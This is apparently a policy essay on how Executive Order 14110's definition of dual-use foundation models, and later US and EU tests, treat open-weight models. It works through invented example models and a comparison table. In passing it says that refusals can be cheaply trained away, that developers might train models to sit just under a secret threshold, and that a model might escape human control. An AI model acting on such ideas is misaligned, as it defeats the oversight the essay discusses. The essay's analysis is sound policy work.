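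The order's reporting requirement for weights fits open-weight models poorly. The text in the Federal Register required companies to report "the ownership and possession" of the weights and the physical and digital security around them. A developer that has posted its weights can still name the owner, but everyone with a copy possesses them, and security can no longer keep them private. The requirement does make sense between the end of training and the release, when a thief could take a model that its developer has not finished testing or may decide to keep private.

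Red-team results are most useful before release, because a developer cannot withdraw a published model if it turns out to have a dangerous ability. After release, the government depends less on the company, since officials can download the model and test it themselves. The order also asked what companies had done to improve their results on these tests. For an open model, that information is of little use if the improvement consists of refusals, which others can remove with little further training.

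The Center for Data Innovation raised a related problem in its comments on the Commerce Department's proposed rule, arguing that open projects sometimes have no clear owner and that their contributors often work informally and across borders. This is a problem for small shared projects but hardly for a model above the compute trigger, because a $70 million training run needs an organisation to pay for it. The problem returns when hundreds of strangers modify the published model.

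It is also unclear exactly which weights the order counts as "widely available". Section 4.6 gives the example of weights posted publicly on the internet, which would include stolen weights that were leaked. NTIA, which carried out the study, instead defined an open model as one whose weights "have been released openly to the public", which suggests a deliberate choice by the developer. Developers can also choose an option between fully open and fully closed, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers or releasing parts of the model in stages.

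### The letter to Biden and the fear of the label

Investors and founders were among the first to object that the order threatened small developers. In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent Biden a letter signed by, among others, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, a French company that publishes open models, Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, and Tobi Lütke of Shopify. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, argued that reporting to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop, the Press Herald reported. He and Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI lab, thought the order could also affect the open-source community.

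These objections to the reporting duty mostly proved wrong. The compute threshold spared small companies, and no open-weight model released while the order was in force is known to have crossed it. But the signatories could not have known in November 2023 that the interim threshold would last as long as the order did. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to replace it, and section 4.6 invited proposals for regulating open models.

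Other critics also worried about the order's effect on small developers. Truth on the Market's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Sees Dangers Around Every Virtual Corner* (2023) asked why a programmer working out of a garage would pursue open-source development if the order covered things like model weights. The Washington Examiner's *Biden’s AI executive order slams small entities* predicted that small players would have a harder time and pointed to the compute thresholds, which no small player could reach. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, told Axios in *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) that the order's approach to open-source software was "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning that it served the companies it claimed to control. His firm invests in those companies' smaller competitors, so it also had a financial stake.

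The stronger version of the complaint is that the label "dual-use foundation model" could discourage people from using or investing in open-weight models. A programmer working alone could not have trained a model with tens of billions of parameters from scratch but could easily retrain one that Meta had published. If Meta's model met the definition, the programmer's copy probably did too. A hospital's lawyers might then hesitate to approve it, and an investor might worry about the export controls that SIIA had mentioned. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether the label had this effect. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B nine months after Biden signed the order, so at least one very large developer was not deterred from publishing.

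Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are often sceptical of claims about AI's dangers, were milder about the order than the investors were. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani's November 2023 article *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, subtitled "Good news on paper, but the devil is in the details", examines whether developers could still publish weights while complying with the order. It sorts the policies that might affect openness into six categories and finds provisions from five of them in the order.

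A later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI safety is not a model property*, poses a greater challenge to section 3(k). NTIA cited it in suggesting that the government could sometimes reduce a risk better by acting where the harm happens than by restricting weights. An email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it. If safety depends mainly on how and where people use a model, then a list of dangerous models is the wrong approach, however many models it includes. The objection is more convincing for fraud than for weapons, because a filter can catch a fake invoice after someone sends it, but a government would not want to rely on catching a pathogen after someone has made it.

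### How NTIA applied the definition

NTIA asked for comments on open models in February 2024 and received 332. Several well-known comments focused on the line between open and closed models and barely addressed section 3(k). The Open Technology Institute (2024), part of the think tank New America, wrote that neither "open" nor "closed" has a decisive definition and asked officials to concentrate on the extra risk that openness creates. The Abundance Institute (2024), a group that promotes new technologies, objected that the government was trying to distinguish between "amorphous concepts". Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology drafted a letter that called for great caution in regulating the publication of open models, according to the Open Source Initiative's summary, *Letter to U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo urging protection of openness and transparency*.

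NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside the order's definition. This settled where the parameter floor lay, at least for NTIA's own purposes. The study did not bind other agencies, but companies could have consulted it for an official view of the threshold.

NTIA also described Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion parameters, and Llama 2 70B as dual-use foundation models. But it wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could already get from the internet. It was unsure how much open models added to the danger of cyberattacks, and it called the evasion of human control a speculative risk. A model that has none of the listed abilities, and could not easily be modified to have them,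 should not meet the definition's capability test.

NTIA treated "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, and it probably applied the second label based on size and generality, without the capability test. Mensch had signed a letter against the order, and eight months later NTIA gave the label to a model from his company, Mistral, without showing that the model was dangerous. This is the best evidence for the claim that the definition was too broad in use, although the agency is more to blame than the text. The label did no visible harm, since NTIA imposed no duty on Mistral.

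The definition also made NTIA's study too narrow. The clearest harm from open models in 2024 came from image generators, which people used to make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. The definition excluded every open text-to-image model, because none had more than 10 billion parameters. NTIA discussed them anyway, explaining that it was extrapolating from smaller models. It also discussed biological design tools, which it thought were relevant at any size if they were capable enough. NTIA's *Recommendations* add that Llama 3 8B, which is below the definition's size floor, beats Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks, and advise the government to develop definitions that do not depend on size alone.

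### Marginal risk

NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, the added danger that NIST later asked individual developers to consider. NTIA's version has three conditions, and a risk has to meet all of them:

1. It is greater for open models than for closed ones.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models.
3. Future open models would add to it, beyond what the models already online make possible.

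In a hypothetical example, 100 fraud schemes a year would succeed if criminals had only search engines and ordinary software. Closed chatbots raise the number to 110, open models already online raise it to 112, and a new open model would raise it to 115. AI would then account for 15 successful schemes, but the marginal risk of releasing the new model is 3 schemes, and only those 3 count as a reason to stop the release.

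The third condition exists because nobody can recall published weights. Banning a model that is already on thousands of computers achieves almost nothing, so a restriction can only be worth its drawbacks for models that are still private. NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

The second condition does not fit well with the rest of the study. Small image generators were already producing abusive images, so under NTIA's own test a larger generator would pose a marginal risk only if it made the problem worse. The framework could not easily account for this serious harm because section 3(k) had fixed which models NTIA was supposed to study.

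Marginal risk is also hard to measure in advance. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, and their findings cannot show what the next model will be able to do. NTIA acknowledged that evidence justifying a restriction might arrive only after the model's release. This is the main weakness of the marginal-risk approach to open weights, and NTIA had no solution to it.

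### Why NTIA chose to monitor

NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Its reasons included the benefits of open models. Hospitals and banks can run them without sending private data to another company, university researchers can study their weights directly, and security teams can use them to find flaws. A ban would also have deprived the government of much of the evidence it needed.

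NTIA recommended that officials collect evidence about particular risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a risk crosses its threshold. The possible actions ranged from tighter controls on laboratory materials to a ban on publishing certain weights, perhaps under export-control law. NTIA noted that some limits on weights could face challenges under the First Amendment, which protects speech. It thought a limit based on a model's demonstrated ability to evade human control would face fewer challenges than one based on what a model expresses. This supports the capability test, since a parameter count does not show why the government needs to restrict a model.

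The plan depended on information that the government mostly lacked. NTIA wrote that the United States did not have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. The agency pointed to the reports under section 4.2(a) as a source of evidence, but the compute trigger excluded every open model then in use, and the order ended about six months after the study appeared. NTIA also wanted to monitor closed models for early warning, because open models usually gain the same abilities later. It called this delay the "policymaking runway".

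### Models that nobody can recall

The argument that the order missed dangerous open models starts with how those models spread. Mistral released Mixtral through BitTorrent, which lets users share pieces of a file directly with one another, so no single website can take the model down. Mistral also cannot see what people do with their copies. OpenAI told NTIA that it was able to disrupt state-backed hackers using ChatGPT partly because they had to go through its servers. Mistral could not do the same to hackers running their own copies of Mixtral.

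In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, a legal briefing for companies. Fable was unavailable to most of the world until July 1, when it returned with extra safeguards. No government could have done the same to a model whose weights were already public.

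Individuals who held copies of an open-weight model had no duties under the order. Section 4.2(a) applied to "companies" developing, or intending to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The next paragraph, on large computing clusters, also covered "individuals" and "other organizations or entities". The drafters evidently could have included individuals in the model provision but did not, so a person who retrained a published model at home did not have to report it, however capable it became.

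The order did not require websites that host models to report on them. In 2023, a commenter on *Reactions to the Executive Order*, a round-up on the forum LessWrong, wondered what would happen if a foreign developer posted a model on Hugging Face, and supposed that the site could comply by reporting that it had done no tests. Under the order's wording, Hugging Face would not have had to report even that, because hosting a model is not developing one.

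DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its V3 model in December 2024, while the order was still in force. By DeepSeek's own figures, V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is 3 percent of the order's compute threshold. An American company that had trained the same model would not have had to report it. The foreign-customer rule in section 4.2(c) had the same threshold, so it would not have covered V3 either.

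DeepSeek published R1, the reasoning model it built from V3, on the day Trump revoked the order. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) cites the company as an example of how adversaries can use openness to save years of work and billions of dollars. NTIA had the same worry in 2024, when many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries, but it also hoped that foreigners would adopt the American models. Mondaq reports that by mid-2026 Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for roughly 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, which means that much of the borrowing is now from Chinese models.

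### The length of the runway

In May 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models. In July it judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out in February and GLM-5.2 in mid-June, about four months later, though Mondaq describes the gap as about six months.

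Either way, the government would have little time to respond. NTIA's study took nine months, and the Commerce Department took more than ten to propose a reporting rule. If the government started writing a rule on the day a closed model first showed a dangerous ability, it would probably still be writing it when an open model caught up.

Cyberattacks may be a partial exception. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which topped a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Yet The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reports, without giving figures, that Kimi K3 trailed leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity benchmarks. Anthropic announced the abilities of Claude Mythos in April, so a lag of four to eight months would bring an open equivalent between August and December 2026. Kimi K3's results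 suggest that it could take longer. Because the model did so much better at coding than at cybersecurity, they also show that a general lag is an unreliable guide to any particular danger.

The Trump administration has not decided how to handle foreign open models. In August 2026, officials told American companies that open-weight models from China would be exempt from the new voluntary tests, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The exemption limits testing less than it seems to, because CAISI did not need the developers' permission to test DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2. However, the government cannot get a warning from a foreign developer before the weights are released.

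Officials have also considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories and bans on particular models. A ban would not stop foreign attackers from using copies they already have. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* argues that a ban would do little to reduce the danger, and that defenders of computer networks use open models too.

The November 2023 argument over open weights has resumed, with larger companies on both sides. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed a letter defending open weights in July 2026. The signatories argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Anthropic did not sign. It replied that it had never advocated a ban on open weights, but warned that people could misuse open models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Most of the signatories have a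 business interest in open models, and Anthropic competes with them.

### One public model and three retrained copies

Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open model from July 2025, is a convenient test of how the order would treat a model and its descendants if it were still in force. By Moonshot's figures, Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations. The model was trained on broad data, has many uses and has far more parameters than the order's minimum, so only the capability test is in doubt.

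The table adds three copies, one real and two invented. The real one is Composer 2, which Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built on a version of Kimi, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The table assumes that Composer 2 is about the size of Kimi K2. In the first invented case, a hobbyist trains away Kimi K2's refusals for a few hundred dollars and posts the result. In the second, a small American start-up spends about $700,000, enough for 10^24 operations, on training Kimi K2 with virology papers and laboratory protocols, and the copy turns out to give beginners serious help in making a pathogen.

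| Model | Meets section 3(k)? | Report due under the compute trigger? | Report due if the definition alone decided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Depends on the capability test | No | No, the developer is Chinese |
| Composer 2 | Depends on the capability test | Almost certainly not | Yes, if it is potentially dangerous |
| Hobbyist's copy | Same answer as Kimi K2 | No | No, the hobbyist is not a company |
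| Start-up's copy | Yes | No | Yes |

None of these developers would have to report under the 10^26-operation trigger. Anysphere would have had to use more than 30 times as much computing as Moonshot did to bring Composer 2 above it. The start-up's copy has taken about 4 × 10^24 operations in total. The lower biology trigger does not apply to the copy, because papers and protocols are text, not biological sequences. The government would therefore not receive a report on the one model in the table that plainly meets the definition.

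The definition disregards safeguards, so a hobbyist's copy of Kimi K2 with the refusals removed has the same legal status as the original. The copy is more dangerous, however, because it makes any dangerous ability behind the refusals available to people who could not have removed them themselves.

If the definition alone decided who had to report, it would cover the start-up, but also a great many harmless copies. The Straits Times reports that Airbnb uses Qwen for its customer service agent. Suppose Airbnb took a Qwen model large enough to meet the definition's parameter minimum and trained it further on old support messages. The copy would keep the original's number of parameters and general knowledge, so if the original met section 3(k), Airbnb would be developing a dual-use foundation model. Under the compute trigger, neither Airbnb nor the start-up would have to report, because retraining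 takes a similarly small amount of computing whether the subject is refunds or viruses.

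## Other ways to draw the line

A rule that made the start-up report its dangerous copy of Kimi K2 would also have made Airbnb report a harmless customer service agent, and the compute trigger would have missed both. Missing both is a serious fault only if some other test could have distinguished them. Officials, legislators and companies have proposed four main alternatives, based on a model's rank among other models, a government measurement of its abilities, the size of the company that made it, or a list of criteria that officials weigh case by case.

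### Four models to try

The alternatives are easiest to compare on the same four models, all of them invented:

- **The hacking model** has 8 billion parameters and finds and exploits software flaws about as well as Anthropic said Claude Mythos did. A company of thirty people made it and keeps its weights private.
- **The genome model** is about the size of Evo and comes from a university laboratory. It can design a virus more dangerous than any known one and can do nothing outside biology.
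- **The retrained copy** is the start-up's version of Kimi K2, which gives beginners serious help in making a pathogen.
- **The harmless giant** is a chatbot that a very rich company trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It is among the best models on general tests, but months of testing, including attempts to retrain it for harm, have found no dangerous ability.

A good test would cover the three dangerous models and leave out the giant. Section 3(k) correctly covers the retrained copy and leaves out the giant, but it misses the hacking model, which has too few parameters, and the genome model, which is also too small and not general enough. The compute trigger would get all four wrong if it replaced the definition.

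The cases are deliberately awkward. Nobody has publicly shown that anything like the hacking model or the genome model exists, and a chatbot that does so well on general tests would probably also write good code. An ordinary flagship model such as Claude Mythos would not show how the alternatives differ, because all of them would probably cover it.

### Rank among the best models

A year after Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) introduced the term "frontier AI model". The term means a general-purpose AI system "near the cutting-edge of performance", as shown by "widely accepted publicly available benchmarks" or by similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall ability.

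The memorandum also kept the order's definitions, so the government now had two terms. In effect, officials used the new one to choose which models to examine and the old one to describe what they were worried about. The AI Safety Institute at NIST was to arrange voluntary tests of at least two frontier AI models before their release. Its guidance on managing risk, however, was to cover dual-use foundation models, and the institute was to contact the developer if an agency found that such a model could do significant harm to public safety.

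A test based on a model's rank has no fixed number that can go out of date. Changing the parameter floor would have required a new order, but the best score on a public benchmark rises as models improve, and anyone can look it up.

The word "near" is as vague as anything in section 3(k), though. Suppose the best model scores 80 on some benchmark and "near" means within 10 points, so a model that scores 72 qualifies. Six months later the best score is 90, and the same model drops out, although it can still do everything it could before. Widening the margin to 20 points would keep it in, but would also have covered every model above 60 at the start. Losing the older model may not matter to a government that wants early warning of new abilities, but it is a mistake for one worried about what criminals can do with the models they have.

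Public benchmarks are also a poor measure of danger. Kimi K3 led a coding leaderboard while trailing badly on cybersecurity, and another model could just as easily lead on cybersecurity while trailing on coding. The memorandum therefore ordered separate tests for danger. It gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, 120 days to develop fast, classified tests of whether AI models could speed up cyberattacks.

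The rank test would probably miss the hacking model, whose general scores would be ordinary for its size. It excludes the genome model because it covers only general-purpose systems. The start-up's retrained copy would rank roughly the same as Kimi K2, because training on virology papers does little to raise a model's mathematics score, so the test can't distinguish that copy from Airbnb's. The test would also cover the large but harmless model, though this error does little damage while the only consequence is an offer of voluntary testing.

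### A capability that the government measures

Under section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a model is a "covered frontier model" if it passes a threshold that officials set through a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities". The order sets no other condition, such as size, breadth or compute. This amounts to the capability test in section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110, narrowed to cyberattacks and with the government doing the measuring.

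The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop the process, in consultation with NIST and White House advisers. It assigned "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who had to consult several other officials. The phrase could mean the choice of threshold or the decision about a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, because they take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. Officials would still make the final decision.

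Whatever its faults, this arrangement sets a threshold and has someone decide which side of it a model falls on, whereas the capability test in section 3(k) was vague and no official had the job of applying it. Developers can also ask the government for a ruling on a model still in development, which Biden's order did not allow for.

A threshold based on test results would cover the hacking model despite its size, if its makers submitted it. The order makes participation voluntary and rules out a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service warned that coverage will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if officials draw the criteria too narrowly. A thirty-person company might never think to submit its model. The threshold would also classify the large, harmless model correctly, but only after someone had built and tested it.

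Testing also burdens a developer more than filing a report did. The order envisions the government having access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the model would stay in a high-security environment during that time, with detailed logs of who uses it and limited access for employees. Having to stop using its best model for a month would hurt a company, so a definition that covered many harmless models would do real damage.

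### What the August framework adds

Officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews in early August 2026. Axios's sources, who had been briefed on it at the White House, said that it defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. Neither state-of-the-art capabilities nor national security risks has a clear definition. The framework also reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

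If the reports are accurate, the administration is again joining conditions with "and", and "state-of-the-art" brings back the problem of defining models by rank. It is also unclear how "national security risks" relates to the order's cyber threshold, since the phrase could cover far more than hacking.

The conditions make more sense given the order's purpose, which Matthew Ferren, in Ferren and Nguyen, describes as giving defenders a head start. Defenders get the new model first, use it to find flaws in important software, and repair as many as they can before attackers have anything as good. A model offers no head start if it is no better than those already on sale or if its weights are already public.

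This explains why the framework ignores open models after release, but not why it ignores them before release. An American company could also hand over its model 30 days before publishing the weights. Defenders would arguably gain more from that than from early access to a closed model, because nobody can withdraw published weights if attackers start using them.

Officials may yet change the rule. They told companies that they were considering adding open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that even companies that work with open weights don't yet know whether they could submit a model. Some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, so being left out of a definition may also harm a company.

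If the makers of the hacking model published its weights, the framework would no longer cover it. Section 3(k) treats open and closed models alike, so the older definition is more protective here.

### The dangers a cyber test leaves out

The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 does not measure help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or a model's ability to evade human control, all of which Section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110 lists. OpenAI applied its High label for biology to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, seven months before it first treated a launch as High for cyberattacks. A cyber test would probably not have flagged ChatGPT agent during the months when OpenAI was most worried about it. For the same reason, Executive Order 14409 would miss both the genome model and the retrained copy, wherever its threshold is set.

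Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order's narrow focus because it leaves out public safety, privacy and civil liberties. Vinh Nguyen welcomed the order but also wanted a wider test that would cover state-of-the-art systems in autonomous operations and scientific reasoning as well as in cyberattacks.

Building a cyberattack benchmark first seems reasonable, because cyberattacks are the easiest of these dangers to test and the NSA knows far more about them than about virology. But the executive order doesn't direct anyone to build a second benchmark.

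The administration appears to think the other dangers matter too. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary AI safety accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models for biosecurity and chemical threats as well as cyber ones. That commitment covers only the companies that signed, so it does not help decide which models are dangerous.

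### A line that nobody outside can read

The order classifies the benchmarking process. The threshold is also classified, and officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order does not classify the framework, but the White House decided not to publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

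The administration has given only a limited defence of the secrecy. Mitchell reports that people defending it have cited national security and the fact that the document is still changing. A White House official told Axios that the government has no obligation to broadcast everything that is unclassified, which is true but doesn't justify keeping this document secret. A Semafor columnist offered a milder explanation, that there is not yet much to hide.

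The case for hiding the benchmark is stronger. Hickok, who opposes the arrangement, accepts that publishing the tests could show adversaries which exploits the government can detect. Developers could also cheat more easily on a published test by training their models to score just below the threshold.

Neither argument applies to the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". The institute had also criticised the Biden administration's attempts to classify models. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, has requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act.

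De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that developers should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will want to review the model, so that they can plan. Export controls have long worked this way. Officials published the encryption key length or chip performance above which a company needed permission, but kept their assessment methods secret. She suggests the same for AI, with a public screen based on compute or broad categories of capability, followed by a classified test.

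The public, meanwhile, can't tell whether the threshold is sensible. If the NSA had set it so high that no model qualified, or so low that every chatbot did, outsiders wouldn't know. They could once have learned something from the model assessments of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, but the centre has stopped publishing its research, according to *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an Associated Press story in Spanish published by N+.

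The framework was still secret on September 10, when CBS News (2026) reported on it. It was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the questions outsiders could not answer. No report of its publication seems to have appeared by early December. On December 3, officials met the companies behind the September accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates set for audits and internal controls under the accord, not the framework.

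Section 3(k) was vague but public. The critics quoted in earlier sections could say what was wrong with its parameter floor, and NTIA could publish its own interpretation. Nobody can do that with a classified number, so errors in it are likely to last longer.

### The size of the company

Another approach is to regulate companies rather than individual models. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed placing duties on the largest developers. They suggested annual spending on AI research as one possible measure of size.

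Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would apply only to developers that train very large models and also have either AI revenue above $500 million a year or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic has since turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress. The draft is private, so its figures may differ.

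A company knows its revenue and budget long before it knows what its next model can do, and auditors already check the figures. A test based on these figures avoids most of the arguments about counting compute, because a company's annual spending doesn't change when it splits a training run in two, moves work from pre-training to reinforcement learning, or combines several small models into one product. The test would also cover models that a company uses internally and never releases.

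Anthropic's test sets a much higher bar than the compute trigger did. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million. At that price, a company that earned less than $500 million and spent nothing on experiments or staff could complete 14 such runs in a year, for $980 million, and still be under the research limit. Developers spend heavily on both, so the gap is smaller in practice, but a newcomer could cross the old trigger well before it met Anthropic's test.

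A developer's wealth is an even cruder proxy for danger than compute. The test would miss the hacking model, the genome model and the retrained copy because a small company, a university and a start-up made them, and it would cover the very large but harmless model because a rich company made it. It would separate Airbnb's copy of a Qwen model from a dangerous flagship model, since Airbnb doesn't train very large models, but it would treat the start-up's copy the same way as Airbnb's.

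Anthropic's draft reduces the burden of covering harmless models by setting a much narrower test for its most severe measure, blocking a model. Covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The government could block a model only if, in the near term, a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control could foreseeably cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

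These are nearly the same dangers that section 3(k) lists, but with the harm quantified. Estimating the probable damage from a model that nobody has misused yet would be very difficult, and Baker Botts's summary doesn't specify how likely the harm has to be. Still, the arrangement applies a broad test to the less burdensome duties and a narrow test to the more burdensome power, while Biden's order used one definition for everything. Anthropic would be subject to its own rules, as would its main competitors. Anthropic could also benefit because the bill would override some state laws on AI.

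### A list of criteria

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses compute to presume that a model poses systemic risk. Its Annex XIII then gives the European Commission a way to designate models that the presumption misses. The Commission can act by itself or after a warning from a panel of scientists, and it has to take seven criteria into account:

1. the number of parameters
2. the quality or size of the training data
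3. the compute used in training, or signs of it such as cost and energy use
4. the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example
5. results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
6. its reach in the European market, which the annex presumes to be large at 10,000 registered business users
7. the number of registered end users

The annex's criteria have no set weights, and a model does not have to meet all of them. Under section 3(k), by contrast, a model that failed any one condition fell outside the definition. An 8-billion-parameter model with alarming results in a cyber evaluation could still qualify under the annex, because its size would be only one factor.

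However, the list applies only to "general-purpose" models, which have to show significant generality, so the genome model would probably escape even though the annex mentions biological sequences. The Act also measures high-impact capabilities against those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the developer of the hacking model could argue that the model equals them at one task and is far behind at everything else. The list's reach criterion, like the usage thresholds in the transparency bills, is a poor guide to the dangers in section 3(k). Judged by its reach, the retrained copy would look trivial, and the Commission might never hear of it.

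Weighing criteria case by case also makes the result hard to predict. One official could stress a model's weak benchmark scores while another stressed its autonomy. Standards, in Kaplow's sense, usually have this drawback, and it is tolerable when only a few dozen models are in question. The Act includes some procedures to compensate. The Commission has to publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk, and a developer can ask for a reassessment starting six months after the designation. The developer of the harmless giant, which is well above the EU's compute line, can also argue from the start that its model doesn't belong on the list.

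De Mooy proposes something similar for the American framework. Like Heim and Koessler, she treats compute as only a screen. She would combine it with evaluations of dangerous abilities, checks for changes after training, and consideration of how the developer releases the model and how widely people use it. She adds that officials need the power to update the criteria, a power nobody had over section 3(k).

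### The four models under each test

| Test | Hacking model | Genome model | Retrained copy | Harmless giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Cover | Cover | Cover | Leave out |
| Section 3(k) | Misses | Misses | Covers | Leaves out |
| Compute trigger alone | Misses | Misses | Misses | Covers |
| Rank on public benchmarks | Probably misses | Misses | Depends on the original's rank | Covers |
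| Executive Order 14409, as written | Covers, if submitted | Misses | Misses | Leaves out, after testing |
| August framework, as reported | Covers, if closed and "state-of-the-art" | Probably misses | Probably misses | Probably leaves out |
| Size of the company | Misses | Misses | Misses | Covers |
| Annex XIII | Possibly covers | Probably misses | Possibly covers | Covers, unless the developer rebuts |

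Section 3(k) does better in the table than its reputation suggests, partly because the table assumes that someone already knows what each model can do. The definition's wording covers the retrained copy, but the order would have relied on the start-up to discover and disclose that its model was dangerous.

The tests based on rank, compute and company size are the easiest to apply, but they all cover the very large, harmless model and miss most or all of the dangerous ones. They make sense only for choosing which developers to question, followed by some test of what their models can do. Executive Order 14409 includes a test of ability but no public criteria for deciding which developers to question first, so the government has to wait for companies to come forward.

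No test in the table clearly covers the genome model. Each requires a wide range of uses, a great deal of money or computing, or skill at hacking, and a university's biological tool meets none of these requirements. Covering it would take a test written for biology that named the dangerous functions, such as predicting how a change to a virus would affect its spread. Whoever wrote that list of functions would have to decide how much of it to publish, since a precise description of what makes a tool dangerous would also help people build one.
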